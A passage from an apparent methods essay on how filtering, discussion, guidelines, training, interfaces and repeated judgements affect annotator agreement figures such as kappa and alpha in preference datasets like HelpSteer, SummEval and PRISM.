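Leaving out ties gives the highest figure here because it removes the pairs people were least sure about. Jin and colleagues offered three labels and still found agreement near 80%. Their pairs may have been easier to judge, since the responses came from 65 models of very different sizes.

### What filtering did to the HelpSteer figures

For HelpSteer2, Nvidia hired about 1,000 annotators through Scale AI. Three people rated each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart. Weighted kappa was low at first and then rose in two stages:

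| Quality rated | Initial kappa | Rise after improvements | Further rise after final filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | +0.241 | +0.085 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | +0.243 | +0.078 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | +0.218 | +0.041 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | +0.123 | +0.011 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | +0.194 | +0.012 |

Several changes contributed to the improvements in the middle column. Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines for difficult cases, kept only the three ratings that agreed best and had reviewers check the work. Scale AI also removed ratings by people it considered untrustworthy or who often disagreed with others. In total, the two companies excluded about half of all annotations. The table doesn't show how much of the increase from 0.465 to 0.706 came from better judgements and how much from deleting ratings that disagreed.

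The last column shows agreement after the researchers removed the roughly 10% of samples on which helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. Kappa rose by 0.085 for helpfulness and by almost as much for correctness, which is closely correlated with helpfulness. Kappa barely changed for complexity and verbosity, which are only weakly related to helpfulness. Nobody re-rated any samples in this step, and the pattern is what one would expect if the filter raised agreement by selection.

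The rise in the middle column extended beyond helpfulness. Agreement on verbosity went from 0.342 to 0.536, which would be surprising if the team had only selected ratings that agreed on helpfulness. Clearer instructions and the removal of careless annotators probably helped.

For HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators chose one of six ratings, from −3 (response 1 much better) to 3 (response 2 much better), with no zero. They could also reject both responses as invalid. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which these were more than two points apart. These two steps raised weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. They then removed the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rating rounded to zero, which raised kappa to 0.878.

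One effect not described in the paper is that this last step removes every pair whose remaining ratings favor different responses. After the earlier filter, such ratings can only be a mixture of −1 and 1, which always averages close to zero. The retained annotators therefore all prefer the same response in each of the final 7,118 pairs, and the 0.878 mostly shows how well they agreed on the strength of that preference.

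HelpSteer3-Preference used the same procedure and reported a kappa of 0.890. Its main text gives no kappa for the raw ratings, so it is unclear from the 0.890 whether its annotators agreed more than those for the earlier dataset. The paper compares this figure with the earlier dataset's 0.878, which excludes near-ties. Because the 0.890 includes them, the fairer comparison is with the earlier dataset's 0.843, which does too.

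In HelpSteer3-Preference, kappa was 0.896 for general requests and 0.857 for multilingual ones, but the multilingual annotators gave fewer strong ratings. The published spread of preferences implies an average squared difference between two annotators of roughly 0.87 for general requests and 0.83 for multilingual ones. The multilingual annotators may therefore have disagreed no more than the others; their kappa was lower because they used a narrower part of the scale.

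### Coin tosses that always agree

If five annotators ignore the outputs and each toss a coin to choose A or B, at least three of them must make the same choice. If the researchers keep only the three most similar votes for each pair, those votes are always unanimous. Raw agreement is then 100% and kappa is 1, although the labels contain no information and the kappa of all five votes would be about 0.

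The six-point HelpSteer scale is not much safer. If annotators picked one of the six ratings at random, the rule used for HelpSteer2-Preference would give these results before the removal of near-ties:

| Ratings | Pairs kept | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Three random ratings per pair | 28% | 0.83 |
| Five random ratings per pair | 100% | About 0.88 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, 3 to 5 real ratings | 90% | 0.843 |

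With five ratings, the filter can't reject any pair. At least three of the five must favor the same response, and any three ratings on the same side of zero are within two points of each other.

Nvidia's annotators were clearly not choosing at random. Their raw kappa was 0.489, and the filter would have rejected far more than 10% of pairs if each had received three random ratings. The kappa of 0.843 after filtering adds almost no evidence, since random ratings could have produced it.

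*The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tests the judgement of AI agents on long tasks, shows how completely a filter can determine agreement. One filter kept a question only if every AI judge picked the labelled answer, so the judges agreed on all the published questions, as the researchers acknowledge. Another filter, meant to remove trivial questions, showed judges only the two candidate answers. Under that condition, two judges agreed on 51.7% of the published questions in one part of the dataset, about the rate expected by chance.

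### The case for filtering

Filtering can still be a sensible way to get better labels. With two options, the three most similar votes out of five always favor the same output as the majority of all five. When annotators disagree because of independent mistakes, the filtered labels are as accurate as any majority vote of five, and only the kappa calculated from the filtered votes is misleading.

Dropping whole pairs can help even more. Take the three explanations for a kappa of 0.36 and keep only the pairs on which three annotators agree. About 52% of pairs survive in each case, but with different effects:

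| Explanation | Single labels, all pairs | Unanimous pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Fallible annotators | 80% of labels are right | 98% are right |
| Unclear pairs | 36% of pairs have a clear winner | 69% have one |
| Divided taste | 20% of labels reflect the minority view | 2% do |

The first two rows give good reason to filter when a team wants a small set of reliable examples, such as a test for reward models. But the last row shows that filtering almost eliminates readers with a minority taste from the data, so the remaining labels make opinion look far more uniform than it is.

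Wang and colleagues accept that annotators can disagree because their preferences differ, and say they chose the two-point limit as a compromise between keeping noise and losing data. They filtered because they expected noisy labels to confuse a reward model, but Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering generally made their own reward model less accurate.

To find out whether filtering has left clearer pairs, researchers need judgements that were not used in the filtering. They could ask new annotators to judge a sample of the remaining pairs and calculate kappa from those answers alone. If the new annotators answered at random, kappa would fall back to about zero.

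### TASTE and its held-out researchers

Baig and colleagues came close to this test. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals from 1 to 5, all written by the language model Claude Opus 4.6. Four people scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not been part of the discussion. For proposals that answered the same question, the results were:

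| Preferences included | Number | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 370 | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 353 | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 76 | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 65 | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 apart | 19 | 83% |

Experienced researchers agreed with each other barely more often than chance until the team selected confident judgements. The team used a language model to help sort transcripts of the discussions by the cause of disagreement. In 17% of cases, one person had simply misread the proposal, but 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from weighing qualities such as importance and novelty differently.

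For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept confident preferences with a gap of at least two points, added comparisons between proposals for different questions, and used each proposal at most ten times. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%, or a kappa of 0.54. Often nobody in the other discussion pair had scored both proposals, so the researchers took a score for each from whoever was available. In a summary of the work, they also give the more usual measure, which requires one other person to have scored both proposals. It is 83%, but it covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

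The 77% figure is much better evidence than a kappa calculated from the votes that survived a filter, because Baig and colleagues selected pairs using one researcher's confidence and scores, and other researchers were free to disagree. They think the estimate is slightly low because people use the scale differently. It could instead be slightly high, because they justified their filters by how much these raised agreement in the same data. The estimate is based on 85 pairs, so its margin of error is at least nine percentage points.

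The 77% figure also applies only to the selected pairs. On those pairs, the best AI model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the chosen preferences 60% of the time, well below 77%. The model's result is not comparable with the 53% rate at which researchers agreed before any selection, because the selected pairs were easier.

### When language models agree with each other

Jin and colleagues gave 300 pairs of responses to three people and six language models:

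| Who judged | Range of agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 77–80% | 78% |
| A person and a model | 74–90% | 83% |
| Two models | 90–96% | 93% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences. The middle row gives this some support, because people agreed with the models slightly more often than with each other. This may be partly because each model's label averaged its scores on four criteria with the responses shown in both orders, while a person made one choice.

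The 93% is weaker evidence. Suppose every pair has a right answer, there are no ties, and all judges make independent mistakes. The first two averages would then mean that people are right 88% of the time and models 94%, so two models should agree on 88% of pairs. They actually agreed on 93%. The extra agreement suggests the models share some mistakes or preferences that people don't have, which is plausible because developers train them on similar text with similar methods.

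In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled 90 items from a pilot study in astronomy, and their kappa was only 0.17. Kappas between models ranged from 0.20 to 0.71, and every pair of models agreed better than any model did with a person. The human labels differed too much to be a reliable standard for judging whether the models were right, and the models' agreement with each other couldn't provide one.

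If a model always gives the same answer to a question, a hundred copies of it will agree perfectly, even on the questions it gets wrong. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) used three differently worded instructions for a single AI judge, which sorted responses by how a model had handled a request. All three versions gave the same label to 75.1% of about 1.8 million items. One person then labelled 105 responses, and the final AI labels matched 35 of the 38 that the person labelled compliant but only 5 of the 27 labelled "safe help". One person's labels can also be wrong, but a mismatch this large means that the person and the judge understood the category differently, and comparing more versions of the judge's instructions might never have revealed this.

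## How training rounds, guidelines and discussion change agreement

Three annotators who scored summaries of product reviews had an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 after one round and 0.80 after a second. Siledar, Nath and colleagues (2024) collected the scores in *One Prompt To Rule Them All* to test how well AI judges' scores match people's. The annotators were master's students with experience in opinion summarization. They scored 13 summaries for each of 32 products on seven qualities, using a scale from 1 to 5. Alpha rose for all seven qualities, and rose most for specificity, from 0.34 to 0.76.

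The second round covered the same summaries. When two annotators' scores for a summary differed by two or more points, all three annotators discussed it until their scores were within one point of each other. This rule removes every large disagreement, regardless of who was right.

Like the HelpSteer filters, the rule can raise alpha even when the original scores are random. If three annotators pick scores from 1 to 5 at random, alpha is about 0. If each required discussion then leaves two annotators at the median of the three original scores and the third one point away, alpha with squared distances rises to 0.77.

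The students' alpha was 0.50 before any discussion, so they were not scoring at random. That figure is a better guide than the one after discussion to how well a fourth annotator would agree with them. The discussions may still have improved the scores, because an annotator who had overlooked a complaint in the reviews could go back and find it. But alpha would have risen just as much if two annotators had talked the third out of a correct score.

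Siledar and colleagues modelled their two rounds on those in *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), where three experts and five crowd workers scored 1,600 summaries of news articles. The experts' alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between rounds. As in Siledar and colleagues' study, the experts went back over the same summaries, but only where their scores differed by more than two points. If two experts were within a point of each other, only the third had to reconsider; otherwise all three did.

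The experts could see each other's first scores. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that this could pull scores towards the average, and they encouraged the experts to remain critical. The procedure still puts pressure on the dissenter to change their score, though they may be the only one to have noticed an error. But correcting a few genuine mistakes could also raise alpha a lot, because squared distances give large gaps between scores so much weight.

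The crowd workers had an alpha of 0.49, higher than the experts' first alpha, but their average scores barely correlated with the experts'. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that the workers scored all four qualities from an overall impression. For one summary containing the words "camera camera camera", the experts gave 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for factual consistency, while the crowd workers gave 2.8 and 3.2.

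A team can resolve disagreements without inflating its agreement figure if it calculates the figure first. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators judged 120 episodes of AI agents at work. On one question, their agreement rose from 65% to 74% (kappa 0.31) after a recalibration. The researchers did not repeat the rounds to reach a target. The annotators settled their remaining disagreements in a meeting, but the published kappa was calculated from their answers before the meeting.

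### Four reasons agreement can rise

Agreement can rise because annotators copy a colleague's answer to an item after seeing or hearing it. They may also understand the task better and notice errors they used to miss. They may adopt a shared convention, such as always putting accuracy before coverage, though another team might have chosen the opposite. Agreement can also rise if the annotators who disagreed most leave.

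Several of these changes often happen together. In HelpSteer2, for example, clearer guidelines coincided with the removal of dissenting annotators. The reason for the Reddit researchers' 95% agreement on comparisons they had discussed is also unclear. They may have seen more in the summaries, or one may have deferred to another.

With chess puzzles, researchers can check whether a discussion led people to a better answer. In *DeliChess*, Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026) had 107 small groups work on three puzzles each. Participants first chose one of five moves alone, then discussed the puzzle in a chat and chose again. A chess engine ranked the moves, and a choice scored 1 for the best move, 1/2 for the second best, 1/3 for the third, and so on.

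Discussion raised the average score from 0.47 to 0.55, but greater agreement was a poor sign that it had helped. Among the discussions that increased agreement, the score rose in 143 and fell in 102. In 60 discussions, somebody started with the best move but the group ended up favoring another. Annotators who discuss two summaries have no engine they can use to check whether this has happened.

### Guidelines that prescribe an answer

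Written guidelines can raise agreement without any discussion. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 crowd workers to three groups of 20, each with different instructions. Each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The posts were unusually contentious, since each had split an earlier group of annotators two to one.

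| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally find the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a one-sentence definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

These figures imply that chance agreement was between 67% and 72% in every group, so differences in label balance don't explain the result. The groups judged the same posts and had no discussions to copy from, so the detailed guidelines are the likely cause. The short definition, which simply asked for an objective judgement, had no visible effect.

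Röttger and colleagues describe the result as annotators applying one specified belief instead of their own. They don't claim that the guidelines taught people what hate speech really is. Guidelines with a broader definition might have produced different labels with an equally high kappa. A company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs annotators to apply one specified belief. But if a team wants to know which answers people like, strict guidelines partly replace the annotators' preferences with those of whoever wrote the rules. Röttger and colleagues argue that low agreement is not evidence of poor data for that purpose.

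Labelling conventions can conflict within a single project. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) studied how later Chinese government directives change earlier ones. The first annotators were told to treat two directives as unrelated only if their subjects clearly differed. Under the final guidelines, two directives counted as related only if they belonged to the same program or policy. Two new annotators studied these guidelines and 90 worked examples, then labelled 30 new pairs separately.

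The two new annotators gave the same label on 20 of the 30 pairs, for a kappa of 0.52, but one matched the older labels on only five pairs and the other on only four. Chang and colleagues had chosen pairs near the boundary, so the two rules would usually conflict less than they did here. Still, the training gave the new annotators a common standard, though the researchers point out that it could not settle whether that standard was right. They report agreement only after the training, so its effect on agreement is also unknown.

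Bad guidelines can make judgements worse. For *RubricBench* (2026), two people compared the same 100 pairs of outputs twice, once with criteria written by people and once with criteria written by a language model. Their choices were 92% accurate with the human criteria and 61% accurate with the model's. The same people judged the same pairs both times, so the annotators' ability can't explain the gap.

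*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which researchers clarified the scoring criteria for AI judges without consulting any human labels. On the SummEval summaries, the judges then agreed more with each other, but their agreement with human experts changed by only −0.007, with a margin of error of about 0.03. Human annotators might respond differently, but a team that rewrites its guidelines until agreement rises also risks making its annotators more consistent without bringing their labels closer to expert judgment.

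### Training, practice and new items

Training should help most when annotators have something definite to learn. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) used a task with a right answer, asking crowd workers whether a person or the language model GPT-3 had written a story, news article or recipe. Each type of training was given to a different group of 390 workers, and each worker judged five texts without discussion.

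| Training | Accuracy | Alpha for the three kinds of text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| Extra instructions | 52% | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| Three practice texts with feedback | 55% | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Three practice pairs with feedback | 53% | 0.06 to 0.08 |

Only the practice texts produced a statistically significant improvement overall, but the improvement was not significant for any single kind of text. The highest alpha, 0.11, came from workers who had read the extra instructions and judged stories. They were right 50% of the time, so what they agreed on did not help them identify the author.

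The practice texts did change how people read. The share of workers' reasons that concerned content doubled from 25% to 50%, while comments on spelling, grammar and style became less common. Clark and colleagues had given workers better things to look for, but GPT-3's stories and recipes contained few reliable clues. Workers also had very little training, with only three practice texts, while annotators in the dialogue study had three rounds of training, which seemed to improve their feedback slightly.

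Practice alone seems to do little to improve agreement. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to identify 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues. Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others, then the first 30 again. In a session early in the work, annotators got answers to general questions but saw no example texts, so that the session wouldn't influence particular judgements.

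By the end, the annotators worked faster and felt much more competent. Alpha rose from 0.319 to 0.327, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among the psychologists and communication experts and fell from 0.290 to 0.286 among everyone else. The same people judged the same dialogues both times without ever discussing the answers, so this study comes close to isolating the effect of experience.

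Agreement tends to rise more after annotators discuss specific cases. For *DementiaBank-Emotion* (2026), five people labelled the emotions in recordings of patients with Alzheimer's disease. Fleiss' kappa was 0.094 on the first batch, then 0.313 on the second and 0.231 on the third, after a workshop on ambiguous cases. The later batches were new recordings, so annotators couldn't simply repeat agreed answers. But those batches may have been easier, and there was no comparison group that skipped the workshop, so we can't tell how much of the rise the workshop caused.

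*You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025) describes four training rounds, each with ten dialogues. Two annotators sorted statements by the psychological defense they showed, and after each round they reviewed their disagreements and updated the guidelines. Kappa was 0.43 in the second round, 0.64 in the third and 0.67 in the fourth. Starting from the second round makes the improvement look larger, because kappa had just dipped after a change of procedure. In the main work, which covered 200 dialogues, kappa was 0.64. Both annotators saw suggested labels from the same software, so some of their agreement may come from accepting the same suggestions.

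Zhu and colleagues provide a rare comparison between corrected answers and later work. Besides studying the chess players, they hired annotators to label each chat message for its function, how tentative it was, and whether an AI moderator could usefully do something similar. In training, candidates labelled 34 messages, saw the researchers' answers and revised their own. Later, the researchers had 12 of the finished dialogues labelled a second time:

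| Question | Training, before seeing answers | Training, after seeing answers | Second labelling of 12 dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Tentativeness | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Usefulness | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.61 |

The figures are Cohen's kappas. Zhu and colleagues warn that the middle column measures how candidates responded to the answers, not whether they would agree independently. Roughly half of the gain remained in the last column for function and usefulness. All of it remained for tentativeness, probably because the guidelines gave annotators the simple rule of looking for words such as "maybe" and "I think". The comparison is rough because the training columns measure agreement with the researchers' answers, while the last column measures agreement between two sets of annotations.

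### Annotators who leave and annotators who join

The chess project trained 14 candidates and kept the 12 who best matched the researchers' answers before being shown them. Selection like this can raise agreement even if nobody learns anything. Suppose four of five annotators agree with each other on 75% of balanced pairs, and the fifth agrees with each of them on 55%. Averaged over all ten pairings of annotators, agreement is 67% and kappa is 0.34. Removing the fifth annotator raises kappa to 0.50. That annotator may have been careless or had different taste.

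Researchers sometimes have good grounds for the first explanation. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which looked for arguments with unstated premises, excluded one annotator from the final phase. That person's work had been uneven throughout and got worse towards the end of each set, which suggests fatigue more than a different opinion.

In the same project, alpha had already risen from 0.02 on the first set of texts to 0.45 on the third while that annotator was still taking part. Between those sets, the researchers first required annotators to break each argument into its parts and later limited the work to controversial content. The annotators were answering a narrower question by the third set, so learning may not explain all of the rise.

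Adding a new annotator can reveal a convention that the existing annotators no longer notice. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two returning ones for the third round, and exact agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 67% of items, while the other two found it in 30% and 25%. The newcomer may have misunderstood the guidelines, or the returning annotators may have learned a threshold during earlier rounds of discussion that the written guidelines failed to convey. In the second case, anyone trying to reproduce the labels from the guidelines would have the same difficulty.

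### The interface and the form of the question

The effects of changing the annotation software are as hard to isolate as those of changing the training. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, worked with six trained annotators who had spent six months choosing the best of five summaries. They then introduced an interface, designed with the annotators' help, that could highlight a chosen word wherever it occurred in the article and summaries.

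Average kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.46 with the new interface. The 500 documents were also different, and the task was harder because annotators now ranked as many of the best summaries as they wished. Annotators also had no experience with the new interface. Kappa was 0.52 over the last 100 annotations, which suggests that some of the drop was temporary.

All six annotators said the highlighting was useful, but one never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that people may praise a tool to please their employer. In their table of agreement between individuals, the annotator who never highlighted anything agreed with the others about as much as before, with an average kappa of 0.44 under the old interface and 0.46 under the new one. Among the other five, the average fell from 0.63 to 0.43. Highlighting may have drawn them to different details, or they may have lost a common way of working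 that the sixth had never shared.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found slightly lower agreement when people compared two responses than when they rated each one, although many teams ask for preferences because they expect the opposite. The study used 33 graduate students and 720 items from Anthropic's preference data. Each student judged the same responses in both formats at different times, rating each response from 1 to 5 in one format and choosing between two in the other. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the preferences, with preference strength included.

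Those two figures describe different judgments, so Dsouza and Kovatchev also worked out which response each student's ratings favored. Kappa for these indirect preferences was 0.38, against 0.40 for the direct ones. They conclude that they have no evidence that preferences are the better data. However, the items that caused the largest disagreements differed between the formats, with an overlap of only about 25%.

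*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, found the opposite. Individual annotators' rankings correlated with the group's ranking at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared items in pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated items one at a time. Annotators used the rating scale very differently. One gave the highest or lowest score to 10% of items, and another to 81%. Subtracting one of a person's ratings from another removes some of these differences, which may partly explain why indirect preferences did so well in the student experiment.

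### How to tell the causes apart

To find out why agreement rose, a team needs new items, the same people and a comparison group without training. It could recruit 20 annotators, have all of them judge one batch of preference pairs, and train a random half. Everyone would then judge a second batch independently. Half of each group should receive the batches in the opposite order, so that an easier batch isn't mistaken for an effect of training. The analysis should include everyone who started, even annotators the team would normally dismiss.

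Even this design can't separate better understanding from a shared convention, since both raise agreement on new items. To tell them apart, the team needs evidence from outside the group. It could plant factual errors in some summaries and see whether trained annotators catch more of them. For matters of taste, it could ask a panel of intended readers which summaries they prefer and see whether training brings the annotators' choices closer to the readers'.

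The causes should then leave different traces, compared with the untrained group:

| Cause | Agreement on discussed items | Agreement on new items, same people | Match with planted errors or readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better understanding | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Shared convention | Rises | Rises | Need not rise |
| Copied answers | Rises | No change | No change |
| Dissenters leave | Rises if the team leaves them out | No change | No change |

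None of the studies above has all of these features. Röttger and colleagues come closest on random assignment and Markiewicz and colleagues on keeping the same people, while Clark and colleagues had right answers to check against. The full design is practical for a preference dataset. If training raises kappa from 0.35 to 0.50 on balanced pairs, each group needs about 290 new pairs, with two labels each, for the difference to be twice its standard error. That makes about 1,160 judgements after training, fewer than half of the 3,000 overall-quality comparisons made by the two annotators in the dialogue study.

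## Repeated judgements and the reasons annotators disagree

Careless mistakes, a lack of preference and differences of taste can all produce the same kappa, but only disagreements caused by differences of taste should persist when annotators judge the same items again. Researchers measure this with test-retest agreement, which is how often one annotator gives the same answer to the same item on two occasions.

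If they also know how often the same annotators agree with each other on the same items, they can estimate how much of the disagreement is lasting:

stable share = (agreement with self − agreement with others) / (1 − agreement with others)

Suppose annotators agree with each other on 68% of pairs and with their own earlier answers on 80%. If only random variation caused disagreement, the second figure would also be 68%. The extra 12 points come from lasting differences between people, which account for 12/32, or 38%, of the disagreement between annotators. The rest is variation within each person.

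Annotators who remember their first answers will look more stable than they are, and those who change their minds for good reasons will look less stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were and saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in the opposite order. Reversing the order is especially useful for preferences because it exposes annotators who always pick the response on the left. They would contradict every earlier choice, whereas they would look perfectly consistent if the order stayed the same.

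### Choices repeated after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small repeat of real preference judgements. Participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer drew on stored information about the participant and the other did not. Participants could call either answer much better or slightly better, or say that the two were about the same. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices:

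| First judgement | Preferred the same answer again | Rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 77% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 61% to 87% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 79% |

People changed their answers on about a third of the pairs, even though the researchers had used a language model to select pairs with substantial differences. The true rate at which people repeat their answers could be anywhere from just over a half to almost four fifths. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the 75 comparisons came from only ten people.

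Strong preferences seem more stable than slight ones, as one would expect, but the 15-point gap is only 1.4 times its standard error. The researchers still relied on this gap when they decided to test their models only on strong preferences. That is a reasonable precaution, but it means the tests don't show how well the models predict slight preferences.

In the 68% figure, a move to "about the same" also counts as a failure to repeat, so some of the 24 changes may have been to a tie rather than to the other answer. In the main study, 18% of judgements were ties. Someone answering at random with that share of ties would choose the same side again only 41% of the time, so the participants were clearly not guessing. How much they would have disagreed with each other is unknown, because each person judged answers to their own questions.

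### Four tasks repeated after two weeks

*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) is a larger test, though it covers labelling tasks rather than preferences. The researchers first searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported test-retest agreement. Many of the others had no use for the measure, but even the 56 often gave weak evidence of consistency over time. Fifteen didn't give enough information to work out the interval between labellings, and most of the rest repeated items in the same session, when annotators could still remember them. Two of the 56 compared different intervals, and both found that annotators became less consistent as the interval grew.

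Abercrombie and colleagues therefore waited two weeks. Sixteen crowd workers completed both rounds of four tasks, each with 50 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They judged whether posts were offensive, whether texts were positive, negative or objective, whether one statement followed from another, and whether a phrase referred to something. The last column applies the formula for the stable share:

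| Task | Agreement with others | Agreement with self | Stable share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 15% |
| Logical entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Reference of phrases | 76.2% | 80.5% | 18% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 23% |

Annotators contradicted themselves on about a quarter of the items. By this estimate, roughly three quarters of the disagreement between annotators would have appeared if each person's judgements had been compared only with their own repeated judgements. The researchers expected lasting differences of opinion mainly in the two social tasks, offensive language and sentiment, but the share of disagreement due to such differences was highest for entailment, which people usually consider objective.

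A few careless workers can't explain the result, because every worker's self-agreement fell between 67.5% and 81.5%. The standard deviation across workers was 4.3 points, and sampling error alone would produce about three, since each worker judged 200 items. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found 74.5% self-agreement on hate speech over a similar interval.

Abercrombie and colleagues also proposed using the two kinds of agreement to diagnose individual items:

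| | People disagree with each other | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| **Individuals are consistent** | Subjective item (14.5% of items) | Straightforward item (40.0%) |
| **Individuals are inconsistent** | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor work (36.5%) | Shared errors or changing values (9.0%) |

To check this scheme, two researchers with relevant training read the items and labelled each one subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels had no significant relation to the annotators' agreement rates. Agreement between the two researchers was also low, with kappas ranging from 0.47 for entailment to 0.02 for reference.

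Abercrombie and colleagues accept that the experiment failed to validate their scheme. The idea may still be right, because each item's self-agreement is estimated from only 16 repeats and has a standard error of about 11 points, enough to put many items in the wrong cell. The averages over all 200 items are much more reliable than the classification of any single item.

### One greeting, three ratings

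Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many annotators have no settled preference to report. They looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI would be. Both datasets use scales of about 100 points.

Neither dataset was designed as a full retest, so the researchers looked for pairs of prompts that were similar in meaning and scored by the same person. They measured similarity with vectors from a language model and called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

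These rates include pairs of judgements that don't contradict each other. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, people gave different scores to different responses, as expected in a rating task.

An appendix table makes the PRISM rate even harder to interpret. It lists 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, and 54.9% of them were inconsistent. The rate is nearly the same for loosely similar prompts (54.0%) and identical ones (54.8%). If people were reacting to small changes in wording, the rate should fall as the prompts become more alike. Most of these pairs probably compare different models' answers to the same question.

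PluriHarms has a similar problem. Its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs Ghafouri and colleagues expected people to find one prompt more harmful. The other three pairs made the same request in different words. Scores within these three pairs differed by more than 15 points 29.2% of the time and by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

Whether two prompts are equivalent is itself debatable. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. A gap that large is hard to defend as a considered judgement, but the average scores for the two prompts were 80 and 65, so many people may have thought the first request sounded more dangerous.

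The most direct evidence comes from 44 PRISM cases in which one person scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by what they thought had gone wrong:

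| Interpretation | Cases | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | Greetings and simple factual answers |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | An answer that is either balanced or evasive |
| Problem with the rating task | 4 | A high score for a reply that only repeats the prompt |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | An AI agreeing with a political statement |

The researchers selected all 44 cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the table can't show how often people are inconsistent or whether most inconsistent annotators lack a preference. Estimating that frequency would also require counting the identical responses that people scored consistently.

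The classification also depends heavily on the type of content. The researchers reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they put all 18 inconsistent ratings of generic content in the first row. They acknowledge that an absent preference and a very unstable one can look the same to an observer.

The annotator may have scored the greeting differently because they compared it with other replies or used the scale differently that day. An annotator whose scores shift by 30 points between sessions can still rank two answers in the same order every time. Unstable ratings are therefore weaker evidence against the reliability of preference pairs than they seem.

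### What filtering by consistency removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed whether the majority judged a request harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. For this analysis they measured inconsistency differently, by comparing the variance in a person's scores within each harm theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with the variance expected from a random set of that person's scores.

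This measure can penalize careful annotators because it shows how strongly a person's ratings follow the theme, not whether they would give the same rating again. Someone who distinguishes a harmless question about privacy from a dangerous one will look less consistent than someone who gives every request about privacy a similar score, even if the careful annotator's scores are perfectly repeatable.

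The half of annotators who were more consistent by this measure gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the less consistent half therefore changes which opinions the majority represents. If some of the removed annotators were more discerning or more tolerant, the filter has discarded differences in judgement that a preference dataset might need to keep.

The paper also doesn't show how its simulation counts lead to the 18.6%. With five annotators per prompt, the majority label flipped on 17 prompts when the researchers used only the more consistent half of the annotators, and on 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The natural comparison would be to remove half of the annotators at random, since some labels would also flip then with samples of five.

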